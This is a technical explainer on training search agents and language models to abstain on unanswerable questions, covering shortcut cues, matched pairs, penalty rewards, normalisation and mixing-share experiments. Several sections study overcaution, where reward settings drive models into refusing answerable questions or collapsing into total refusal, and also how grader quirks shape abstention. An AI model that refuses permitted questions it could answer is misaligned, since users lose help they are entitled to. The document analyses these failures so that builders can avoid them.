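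A builder who wants to keep such questions should search for each one again shortly before training and drop any that someone has solved. Problems that mathematicians have proved impossible, such as trisecting every angle with only a compass and straightedge, don't need this check. But questions about them have a definite answer, so the agent should explain that the problem can't be solved.

Adding a date to a question can also keep it from expiring. "How long had Elon Musk been married to his spouse in October 2023?" will always have a false premise. But few users phrase their questions this way, so if only the unanswerable questions have dates, a model can use the dates to identify them.

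### How agents learn the wrong cue

That is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with whether the answer is missing. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed how completely a model can depend on one. They fine-tuned T5-XL, a Google language model, on items from Natural Questions. Some items came with a passage that answered the question, and others came with a randomly chosen passage, for which the correct output was "unanswerable".

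The team then tested the model with three kinds of passage that don't answer the question. ChatGPT wrote two of these kinds, one related to the question and the other related to the answer. For "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", the first praises the performance in *Game of Thrones* without naming anyone, and the second describes Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin but doesn't mention the role. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model abstained.

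| Unanswerable items in training | Random passage | Related to the question | Related to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages only | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The first model had apparently learned to detect when a passage was off topic. That works for random passages, but a search engine usually returns passages related to the question, and the model almost always answered when given those.

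Adding the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, which people wrote to suit the accompanying paragraph, appears to solve the problem, but the 99.9% score may overstate the improvement. The related passages in this test never contain the answer, so a model that labeled every question unanswerable when the passage was in ChatGPT's style would score just as well. Testing the model on ChatGPT passages that do answer the question would show whether this is happening.

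Builders can find harder passages without paying people to write questions. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) pairs a question with the paragraph closest to it in meaning instead of a random one. The closer a paragraph is to the question, the more likely it is to contain the answer, so harder items need more checking for label errors.

Evidence deletion usually avoids the off-topic shortcut because the search engine returns the next most relevant passages. In the Kaepernick example, Yang and colleagues' agent still found several biographical passages about him and abstained because none gave his nickname. But if a builder removes nearly everything on the subject while trying to eliminate leaks, the remaining results will be off topic and the shortcut will work again. The builder can check for this by comparing how closely the top results match the question before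 and after deletion.

The wording of a question can also reveal whether it is answerable. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, a model given only the questions predicted which ones were answerable with over 70% accuracy on Natural Questions and TyDi QA. Some of the questions it classified correctly contained phrases such as "which of the following", which make no sense without a list. On SQuAD 2.0, its accuracy was only 63%, probably because crowdworkers had written the unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones.

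These accuracies should be compared with that of a program that always predicts "unanswerable". According to Abdumalikov and colleagues, the annotators of Natural Questions found no relevant passage for 50.5% of the questions and no simple answer for a further 14.7%. Such a program would be right about half the time, or nearly two-thirds of the time if the second group also counts as unanswerable. So a question's wording may be a much weaker clue to whether it is answerable than an accuracy of 70% makes it seem.

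Another sign of shortcuts is that a classifier does much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that a classifier caught about 87% of unanswerable questions from its own dataset, but did 30.2% worse on average on other datasets. A method that uses a single direction in the language model's activations did only 7.4% worse. Unanswerable questions from different datasets therefore seem to have something in common, which the classifier partly missed because it relied on cues specific to its training dataset.

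### Matched pairs and other defences

The best protection against shortcuts is to pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one that differs only in what makes the first unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does this with language puzzles, in which a solver works out the rules of a language from a few examples. Deleting one example makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the two versions differ by only one line. SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware don't pair their questions this way.

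Deleting evidence automatically produces pairs of answerable and unanswerable versions of the same question. Because the wording is identical, it can't help the agent tell which version is answerable. Yang and colleagues used such pairs in training. At each step, the agent attempted a question six times with the intact collection and six times with a changed one, for example with the key passage deleted. To earn reward on both versions, the agent has to answer when the passage is present and abstain when it has been deleted.

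SUM could have worked the same way, because every rewritten problem has an original. But Song and colleagues replaced the originals in the training set instead of keeping both. A builder who follows their method can put the originals back with no extra work, provided that the added questions don't change the intended share of unanswerable ones.

False-premise questions also need to be paired with similar questions whose premises are true. "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" has a false premise, because he did not play in that tournament. It can be paired with the same question about the 2022 French Open, where he lost in the quarter-finals. An agent that has learned to deny the premise of any question about Djokovic's defeats in 2022 will get the French Open question wrong.

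The intact version of a question and the version with its key passage deleted must go in the same part of the data. If the agent trains on the intact version and is tested on the other, it may remember the answer, which will be scored as a guess. Yang and colleagues also made a version of each question in which the key passage states a different answer. An agent that finds the edited passage but still gives the original answer is relying on memory.

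Pairing answerable and unanswerable questions doesn't remove every difference between them. Deleting a condition makes a problem shorter, and a rewriter model leaves traces of its own style. A length limit helps with the first problem, and OverSearchQA's builders used one when they matched questions. To reduce differences in style, a builder can send the answerable questions through the same rewriter with an instruction to make a harmless edit, such as cutting a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Yang and colleagues applied the same principle to the true and false claims they planted in their collection, using the same generated text for both and changing only the answer.

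A simple text classifier can show whether these precautions have worked:

1. Take equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and split them into training and test parts with each pair kept together.
2. Train a basic classifier that sees only which words each question contains and how often. TF-IDF, a standard method, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others.
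3. Measure its AUC on the test part. This is the probability that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is pure chance and 1 is perfect separation.
4. If the AUC is well above 0.5, look at the words with the most weight, fix the questions that contain them and repeat.
5. Do the same with the search results, since an empty list or a run of off-topic passages can be as revealing as an odd question.

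There is no agreed pass mark, but Yang and colleagues accepted an AUC of 0.60 to 0.68 when they tested whether wording separated their true claims from their false ones. That is low but still above chance, which is 0.50. A low score is also less conclusive than a high one, because a language model can pick up patterns that a word count misses.

Questions that nobody can answer nearly always fail this test because they contain phrases such as "in 2050". The builder can weaken this cue by adding answerable questions about the future, such as "Which city will host the 2032 Summer Olympics?" The answer is Brisbane, so an agent that abstains whenever it sees a future date will get the question wrong.

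## How the reward and the share together decide when an agent abstains

Even with perfect labels, how often an agent abstains depends on how many of its training questions are unanswerable and on the reward for each response. The simplest reward for a mixed training set is the one Song and colleagues used for maths problems. It gives 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, and 0 for everything else. The next three parts use arithmetic to apply this rule to search agents, and Song and colleagues did not report these results.

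### How strong the evidence must be

Suppose an agent has finished searching and has to respond. Three numbers decide whether abstaining earns more than answering:

- **u** is the share of unanswerable questions in training.
- **p** is the chance that the agent's best answer is right if the question is answerable.
- **L** is how many times likelier the search results are for an unanswerable question than for an answerable one.

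Before the search, the odds that the question is unanswerable are u to (1 − u). The search results multiply those odds by L. Abstaining earns 1 if the question is unanswerable, and answering earns 1 if the question is answerable and the answer is right. Abstaining therefore pays when

L > (1 − u) × p ÷ u

| Chance of being right if answerable (p) | u = 1% | u = 10% | u = 30% | u = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
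| 0.2 | 19.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 59.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 89.1 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the agent's searches find nothing useful on 90% of unanswerable questions and, because it sometimes searches badly, on 30% of answerable ones, so finding nothing has an L of 3. If the agent still has a 60% chance of knowing the answer from memory, it should guess at a 10% share and abstain at a 30% share. At a 50% share the bar is below 1, so it should abstain even when the results slightly favour an answer existing. If its chance of being right is only 20%, which is more realistic after a failed search, it should abstain even at a 10% share.

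The abstention rates that Yang and colleagues measured in EchoSpec give a rough idea of L for real agents. When permitted to abstain, Search-R1 did so only 1.2 times as often when the evidence was deleted as when it was intact. For their own Llama agent, the ratio is 2.1. If an agent would correctly answer about 20% of the answerable questions it declines, abstaining becomes worthwhile once the share of unanswerable questions exceeds 14% for Search-R1 and 9% for the Llama agent. The threshold is therefore lower for an agent that is better at recognising missing evidence.

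An agent needs stronger evidence on false-premise questions, because a correction earns reward only if it is right. If half of the agent's corrections are right, the required L doubles.

The agent also still applies the odds it learned in training when people use it. With p at 0.6, an agent trained at a 30% share learns to abstain when L exceeds 1.4. If only 5% of its users' questions are unanswerable, it should abstain only when L exceeds 11.4, so it will decline many questions that it should have attempted. A share that makes learning easy can therefore be too high for the agent's users.

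### When refusing everything earns more than answering

An agent can also ignore the evidence and give the same kind of response every time. Refusing everything earns u on average. Answering everything earns (1 − u) × q, where q is the agent's average accuracy on answerable questions. Refusal earns more once

u > q ÷ (1 + q)

Refusing every question earns more reward than answering every question when the share of unanswerable questions exceeds a limit that depends on the agent's accuracy on answerable ones. The limit is 17% for an agent with 20% accuracy, roughly what Jin and colleagues' agent achieved on MuSiQue, and 32% for an agent with 47% accuracy. For a perfect agent it is 50%, so refusing everything earns more for any agent if more than half of the training questions are unanswerable.

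Accuracy usually rises during training, so a share of unanswerable questions that would suit the finished agent may be too high at the start. If 25% of the questions are unanswerable, an agent that begins at 20% accuracy earns 0.25 by refusing everything and 0.15 by answering everything. Answering everything would earn 0.35 if the agent could reach 47% accuracy. But refusing is easier to learn than searching, and an agent that always refuses has no successful searches to reinforce, so its accuracy doesn't improve.

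An agent that can partly tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones can earn more than either blanket strategy. Suppose it abstains on 60% of the unanswerable questions and still gets 18% of the answerable ones right, because its abstentions on answerable questions fall mostly on those it would have missed. It then earns 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.285. Group-relative training also helps, because one correct answer among eight attempts is enough to give the abstentions in that group a negative advantage.

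Exceeding the limit is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't mean that training will collapse. A builder can calculate the limit from the starting model's accuracy, measured with the search tool and limits that training will use. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 18% of the intact EchoSpec questions correctly, which gives a limit of 15%. If the planned share is higher than the limit, raising accuracy first is safer, either with a cold start or some training on answerable questions, as long as the model still abstains sometimes.

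### Why many unanswerable questions may have no effect

Eliminating abstention causes the opposite problem. None of the seven released search agents that Yang and colleagues tested abstained on more than 0.2% of deleted-evidence questions under its own prompt. If an agent abstains in 0.2% of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one abstention is

1 − 0.998⁸ = 1.6%

The other 98.4% of groups contain eight wrong answers and produce no learning signal. If 10% of 5,000 training questions are unanswerable, only about eight of those 500 would produce any signal in one pass. An abstention has a large advantage, +2.65, when it appears, but the agent needs about 63 groups, or 500 attempts, to produce one.

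| Abstention rate on unanswerable questions | Groups of eight with at least one abstention |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |

These figures assume that every question has the same abstention rate. If the rare abstentions all occur on a few odd questions, even fewer groups contain an abstention.

Penalising wrong answers more heavily doesn't help, because eight wrong answers still get identical rewards. Tripling the share of unanswerable questions from 10% to 30% would only triple the number of useful questions, from eight to 24. The agent first has to start abstaining, either through a cold start that includes some good abstentions or with a prompt that permits them. At the 36.6% abstention rate that Search-R1 reached with such a prompt, 97% of groups would contain at least one abstention.

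Anyone adding unanswerable questions to an existing agent's training should therefore first sample a few hundred of its attempts and count how often it abstains. If it never does, a training run could make a reasonable share of unanswerable questions look useless.

### Charging for wrong answers

Under the simple reward, an agent that knows the question has an answer should always guess, even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. A wrong-answer penalty, written λ, changes this. A correct answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. If the agent's chance of being right is P, answering earns P − λ(1 − P) on average, which is above 0 only when

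P > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

This is the abstention threshold. Yang and colleagues prove it for their own reward, and statisticians have known the rule since 1970.

| Wrong-answer penalty (λ) | Abstention threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 82% |
| 9 | 90% |

A penalty makes abstention worthwhile even in a training set with no unanswerable questions, because the agent will be unsure of some answerable ones. If the set also contains unanswerable questions and abstaining on them earns a reward of 1, raising either their share or the penalty favors abstention. Suppose the search results give no clue about whether a question is answerable (L = 1), and the agent has a 60% chance of being right if it is. At a 10% share, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if the penalty λ exceeds 0.96. At a 30% share the threshold falls to 0.21, and at a 50%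 share abstaining is better even with no penalty. A builder who raises both the share and the penalty may therefore get far more abstention than they would expect from either change alone.

In EchoSpec, λ is 0.1, and a correct answer earns only 0.25 if the agent never retrieved the passage that supports it. For an answerable question, this lower reward raises the threshold from 9% to 29% when the passage is missing from the agent's results, so the agent has more reason to keep searching or abstain than to guess.

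Yang and colleagues also varied the penalty, λ, in runs without a cold start. As λ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, abstention on deleted-evidence questions rose from 31.3% to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%, while accuracy on intact questions fell from 24.7% to 20.9%. Most of the increase in abstention came from raising λ to 0.05. Agents trained without a penalty probably still abstained on 31.3% of these questions because the training mix included deleted-evidence questions, where abstaining earns full reward.

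### TruthRL: plus one, zero, minus one

The best-known version of this reward, from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), sets λ to 1. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* compares this with a two-level reward that gives −1 for anything except a correct answer. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. The two-level reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-level reward gives them 0 and −1, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1.

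The same reward discourages abstention on questions the model can answer. Wei and colleagues found that the proportion of abstentions rose during training in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, but fell in groups that also contained a correct answer.

They trained models on CRAG questions, with retrieved documents already in the prompt, so the models didn't have to search. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG were:

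| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points, which is a good trade for most users. The trade was less favourable on MuSiQue, where correct answers fell by over two-fifths, from 26.1% to 15.0%, while wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%. A threshold of 50% makes such a loss likely on hard questions, because a model that is right a quarter of the time should decline most of them. This is over-refusal if a wrong answer harms the user less than a right one helps.

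Wei and colleagues then changed the reward for abstaining, while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The thresholds in this table follow from the rewards, and the percentages are the team's results on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
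| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. The team concluded that 0 is best, but they scored the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is also what a reward of 0 trains a model to maximize. If a wrong answer did more than 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good, 0.5 would have been better.

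The grader can also shift the threshold. When the team replaced their judge model with a rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on nearly every question, answering 3.6% wrongly and almost none correctly. The checker probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the checker accepts only 70% of its right answers, its apparent accuracy is 42%, below the 50% threshold, so abstaining earns more reward. Many search-agent trainers use exact matching, which has the same weakness, so they should check how many correct answers it rejects before adding a penalty.

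### How normalisation cancels the penalty

In group-relative training, the division by the group's standard deviation can erase the penalty that the trainer chose. Take eight attempts at one question, of which two abstain and six give wrong answers:

| Penalty (λ) | Abstention, after subtracting the average | Wrong answer, after subtracting the average | Abstention, after also dividing | Wrong answer, after also dividing |
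|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4.5 | +3.375 | −1.125 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The average and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the penalty λ, so λ cancels. Yang and colleagues prove this for every group that contains abstentions and wrong answers but no correct answer. With k abstentions among G attempts, each abstention gets +√((G − k) ÷ k) and each wrong answer gets −√(k ÷ (G − k)).

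The cancellation matters most when the penalty is small. A trainer who sets λ to 0.1 wants the agent to attempt any question on which it has more than a 9% chance of being right. But on hard questions most groups contain no correct answer, and in those groups the division turns the small penalty into a strong incentive to abstain. When Yang and colleagues trained with λ at 0.1 and the usual division, abstention on answerable questions reached 61% to 79% within 50 steps. They then subtracted the average without dividing, which let them control abstention through λ again.

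A related distortion appears once an agent abstains in most attempts. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, again whatever the value of λ. Training then encourages answering only if the agent is right more than half the time. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division in effect replaces every penalty with 1 when answers are this rare. With λ at 0.1, the threshold rises from 9% to 50%, and the agent abstains too often. With λ at 4.5, it falls from 82% to 50%, and training encourages answers that the trainer meant to discourage.

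TruthRL uses the same division but avoids this distortion because its penalty is 1. For any other penalty, a builder should remove the division before tuning λ. Otherwise, two runs with different penalties may behave almost identically, and the builder could wrongly conclude that the penalty has little effect.

### Drift to total refusal

Even without the division, a model could still collapse into refusing everything. Che and colleagues analyse what happens when a model learns from the penalty step by step instead of adopting the best policy for it immediately. In their account, the model first chooses to answer with probability s, and training then nudges s up or down.

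Each nudge is proportional to s × (1 − s). This factor is 0.25 at s = 0.5, but only about 0.001 at s = 0.001. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore changes very slowly, even if answering would earn reward. Sampling makes this worse because, if a model answers in one attempt out of 1,000, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions and produce no signal.

Trainers often use a KL anchor to prevent such drift. It deducts reward as the model moves away from its starting version, using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. But Che and colleagues show that the anchor's effect on the decision to answer contains the same factor, s × (1 − s), so it weakens along with the reward's effect as the model approaches total refusal.

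The collapse they describe requires three conditions:

1. **Answering everything loses points on average.** The agent's average chance of being right across the training set is below λ ÷ (1 + λ).
2. **Questions share a limited internal signal.** When training lowers the chance of answering hard questions, it also lowers the chance of answering easy ones.
3. **Abstention is a choice the model makes during training**, and not a rule that the developer applies afterwards.

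In the models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For example, an agent that could learn a separate decision for each question would settle close to the correct threshold.

A builder can check the first condition before training. The next table gives the penalty above which answering every question loses points, if abstaining always earns 0. These values follow from the condition and aren't from the paper.

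| Accuracy on answerable questions | No unanswerable questions | 10% share | 30% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 43% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 1.70 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Adding unanswerable questions lowers the safe penalty because every direct answer to them is wrong. With λ at 1, an agent with 43% accuracy, which Jin and colleagues' agent had on HotpotQA, meets the first condition even without unanswerable questions. A λ of 0.1 is below every limit in the table, but once most attempts abstain, dividing by the standard deviation removes that margin by making the penalty act like a penalty of 1.

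If an agent loses points by answering, its average reward starts below 0 and rises towards 0 as it stops answering. On the usual training chart, this looks like steady improvement, so a trainer should also plot the percentage of questions that the agent answers.

### What the collapse experiments show

Che and colleagues tested their account on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions and no search. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that the first condition held. They restricted the first token of each response to two options, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could directly read the probability that the model would answer.

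They then tracked 500 separate questions of the easier kind. In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the team forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

In a control run, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so penalties on the hard questions had taught the model to decline the easy ones in the original run. Normalisation can't explain the result, because the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

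The 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed into refusal within ten steps and stayed there for about 6,000. It then recovered by itself, between steps 6,300 and 7,900, to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. This was a single run, but it fits the theory, in which total refusal is a very long plateau, not a permanent state. Few developers would keep training an agent that had refused nearly everything for thousands of steps.

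TruthRL's results give some reason to doubt that the collapse is as common as the conditions suggest. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data may not have met the first condition, which is plausible for the models that received documents but less so for those that did not. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every CRAG question after two-level training and got only 35.3% right, well below the 50% threshold. Yet after three-level training it abstained selectively, still answering about a third of the questions and getting roughly three-quarters of those right.

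The second condition may explain the difference. A model that reasons before it responds, as TruthRL's did, can judge each question separately, whereas Che and colleagues' models had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals in free text. A search agent is more like TruthRL's models in this respect, because it sees its search results before it decides. Its risk of collapse is probably lower, though no search experiment here isolates that risk.

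### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. The developer later chooses a threshold and has the system withhold any answer whose confidence falls below it. The reward for each answer is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much correctness counts.

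The squared term is the Brier score, which penalizes the model least on average when it reports its true chance of being right. If the model is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3, it loses 0.21 on average. If it reports 0.9, it loses 0.57. This incentive to report accurately doesn't weaken as the model becomes more cautious.

The Brier score alone would give a model an incentive to answer hard questions wrongly. A model that is right 30% of the time could reduce its average loss from 0.21 to 0.09 by getting only 10% right and reporting a confidence of 0.1. It could reduce the loss to 0 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0. The correctness term removes this incentive, and the team shows that its weight, α, must be greater than 1. With α at 2, the value they used, the average reward is 1.39 for being right 30% of the time and 1.11 for being right 10% of the time.

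Models trained this way saw the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. With the threshold applied, the smaller model answered between 78% and 81% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Its average Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run of the larger model ended with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and a loss of 0.05.

In a simulation with λ = 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. A model trained with the penalty answered none. A model trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

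The team trained a simple classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal state after the question, rather than having the model write its confidence as text. The classifier was the weak point in the smaller model. A search agent would need to report its confidence after seeing the search results, because that is when it learns whether the evidence is missing.

The method could still suit unanswerable questions well. Every direct answer to such a question is wrong, so the correct confidence is always 0, and each attempt provides training signal for the confidence report even if the agent never abstains. That would avoid having a useful signal in only 1.6% of groups. The developer could also adjust the threshold after training, based on how often users ask unanswerable questions or how much a wrong answer would harm them.

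But a user can't tell from a low confidence score whether the premise is false, the question is ambiguous or the passage is missing. The agent would still need training to explain why it has no answer, and to correct a false premise instead of just reporting low confidence.

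## How large a share: the mixing experiments

Although arithmetic can identify risky shares of unanswerable questions, finding one that works requires training runs. The published results vary widely. Song and colleagues found 10% enough for three of the four models they trained on maths problems. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) chose 22% for an assistant that answers bank customers from retrieved documents. The share chosen in *Omni-Persona* (2026) was 37.5%, for a model that answers questions about people after matching their pictures and voices to stored profiles.

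*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used questions tied to dates, such as who an actress's husband was from 1966 to 1967, although she had divorced in 1965. Making 12.4% of the training questions unanswerable had little effect on the model, and at 50% it refused every question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) compared training with about 30% unanswerable questions to training with none. Zhang and colleagues varied the share for real search agents and got opposite results depending on whether the agent had a cold start.

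### The results side by side

All numbers in the table are percentages, and a dash marks a missing figure. The table omits the banking sweep because Katerenchuk and colleagues report its outcome but not the score at each step.

| Task and model | Shares tried | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Right on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 / 10 / 30 / 50 | 1 / 83 / 95 / 95 | – | 55 at 0, 45 at 50 |
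| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 / 10 / 30 / 50 | 6 / 91 / over 80 / over 80 | – | 50 to 53 throughout |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 / 10 / 30 / 50 | 5 / 13 / 90 / 95 | – | 49 up to 30, 43 at 50 |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 / 10 / 50 | 0 / 75 / 98 | – | 36 at 0, 25 at 50 |
| Search agent, no cold start | 0 / 10 / 20 / 30 | – | 0.5 / 6.0 / 29.3 / 52.2 | 47.2 / 48.3 / 42.5 / 30.5 |
| Search agent, after a cold start | 0 / 10 / 20 / 30 | – | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.4 / 1.8 | 54.4 / 54.5 / 55.1 / 55.7 |
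| Search agent, supervised training only | 0 / 10 / 20 / 30 | – | 0.0 / 10.9 / 13.1 / 10.7 | 53.0 / 52.5 / 51.2 / 50.5 |
| Pictures and voices, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0 / 50 | 0.6 / 63.0 | – | 43.0 / 24.3 |
| Questions with dates, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.4 / 50 | rarely / always | – / always | – |
| Mixed topics, Qwen2.5-3B | 0 / 30 | 4.4 / 68.1 | 0.5 / 20.4 | 67.5 / 57.2 |

(For maths, the abstention figures at 0% and 10% are averages over three test sets. The other maths figures are approximate readings from training curves.)

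The search-agent rows come from tests with only answerable questions, so they show how much a larger share of unanswerable training questions harms performance on answerable ones, but not whether it helps agents handle unanswerable ones. The harm is less clear in the maths rows, because a fall in accuracy could come from refusals or from worse answers.

### What the extra questions cost

In Song and colleagues' runs, replacing 1% of the training problems with unanswerable versions had almost no effect. Replacing 10%, or about 4,000 problems, raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 1% to 73% on the team's own unanswerable test problems, and from 1% to 81% on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people. The four models lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy on average across five ordinary maths tests. The largest losses were on a set of 40 competition problems, where three of the models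 dropped by 7 to 10 points.

Raising the share of unanswerable problems beyond 10% helped Qwen2.5-7B much less. Refusals rose from about 80% at a 10% share to 95% at 30%, and stayed there at 50%. Accuracy fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to 45% at a 50% share.

Some of that loss may come from less practice on solvable problems rather than from caution. At a 50% share, the model practises on half as many solvable problems in the same number of steps. A run on half the solvable problems and no unanswerable ones would have shown how much accuracy falls from lost practice alone.

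Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by contrast, refused only 1% of Song and colleagues' unanswerable test problems at a 10% share. At 30%, its average refusal rate rose to about 90%, and its accuracy was still near 49%. A builder who tried only 10% on this model would have concluded that the method doesn't work.

Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, about half of them unanswerable, and then ran reinforcement learning with about 30% unanswerable problems. The finished model's accuracy on answerable questions was 57.2%, compared with 67.5% after the same training without unanswerable data, so including that data lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. The finished model also declined one answerable question in five. Liang and colleagues emphasise the improvement from 48.8%, which was the model's accuracy before this training.

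In return, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 63.7 points. If every correct response counts the same, the break-even formula used earlier for cautious prompts gives 10.3 ÷ (63.7 + 10.3), or 14%. The unanswerable data was therefore worth including if at least 14% of users' questions are unanswerable.

### Whether the habit carries over to other subjects

Song and colleagues argue that unanswerable maths problems, which are easy to make in bulk, teach a model to abstain on unanswerable questions in any subject. They tested this on SelfAware, a set of factual and philosophical questions. After training on maths problems of which 10% were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, up from 1%, and the instruction-tuned version refused 99%.

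The test used only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions, and the study tested answerable questions only in maths. A model that solved well-posed maths problems and answered "I don't know" to everything else would have scored 100%. SelfAware also contains answerable questions, so anyone repeating the experiment can easily check whether the model declines to answer those too.

SelfAware is also an easy test. Liang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before they trained it, already refused 82.3% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions when the prompt allowed it, but only 9.4% of those in their own, more varied test set. A high refusal rate on SelfAware is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a missing fact.

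The other results are more informative because they include answerable questions. On multiple-choice questions from PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure people and things, training raised refusals from 35.8% to 60.6% on unanswerable questions and only from 8.6% to 12.0% on answerable ones. The model therefore got better at judging which questions to refuse. But on exam questions from MMLU, refusals on unanswerable questions barely changed, from 15.0% to 14.6%. The supervised examples also covered general knowledge, medicine and several other subjects, so the PopQA improvement can't be attributed to the maths examples alone.

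Zhou and colleagues saw abstention almost disappear outside the training subject. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions with dates and tested it on SQuAD 2.0. Before training, the model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, but also wrongly abstained on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning, those counts fell to 11 and 4. Supervised training on the same subject reduced abstention much less, to 1,052 correct abstentions and 665 wrong ones.

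A search agent should therefore train on the kinds of unanswerable question it will meet. Maths problems might be a useful supplement, but nobody has shown that they can replace questions whose evidence is missing from a collection.

### The same shares in a search agent

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It made 16 attempts at each training question, and its prompt allowed it to abstain. They tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

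Without a cold start, refusals climbed steeply. Whether that is bad depends on which questions the agent refused. The published rates allow a rough check, treating each run as if it continued from the one before:

| Change in share | Extra refusals | Change in right answers | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 5.5 points | +1.1 | −6.6 |
| 10% to 20% | 23.3 | −5.8 | −17.5 |
| 20% to 30% | 22.9 | −12.0 | −10.9 |

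The first 10% looks like a clear gain, although a one-point difference in accuracy could be chance. Raising the share from 10% to 20% removed three wrong answers for every right one lost. Beyond 20%, the agent seems to have refused questions almost regardless of whether it would have answered them correctly. About 60% of the answers it gave at the 20% share were right, so refusing 22.9 points' worth of them at random would have lowered accuracy by about 14 points, close to the actual drop of 12.

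The damage was worst on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets. At a 30% share of unanswerable questions, the agent refused 75.1% of MuSiQue questions and got 9.4% right, down from 27.4% with no unanswerable questions. Of the questions it did answer, it got 37.8% right, slightly below the 40.3% at a 20% share. That figure would have risen if the agent had been becoming more selective.

After a cold start, the same shares of unanswerable questions had almost no effect. At 30%, the agent declined to answer 1.8% of questions, and its accuracy was 1.3 points higher than with none, a difference within the noise. Most of the few refusals were on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the rate reached 3.3%. The run lasted only about 100 training steps, so abstention may have been about to rise sharply when it ended.

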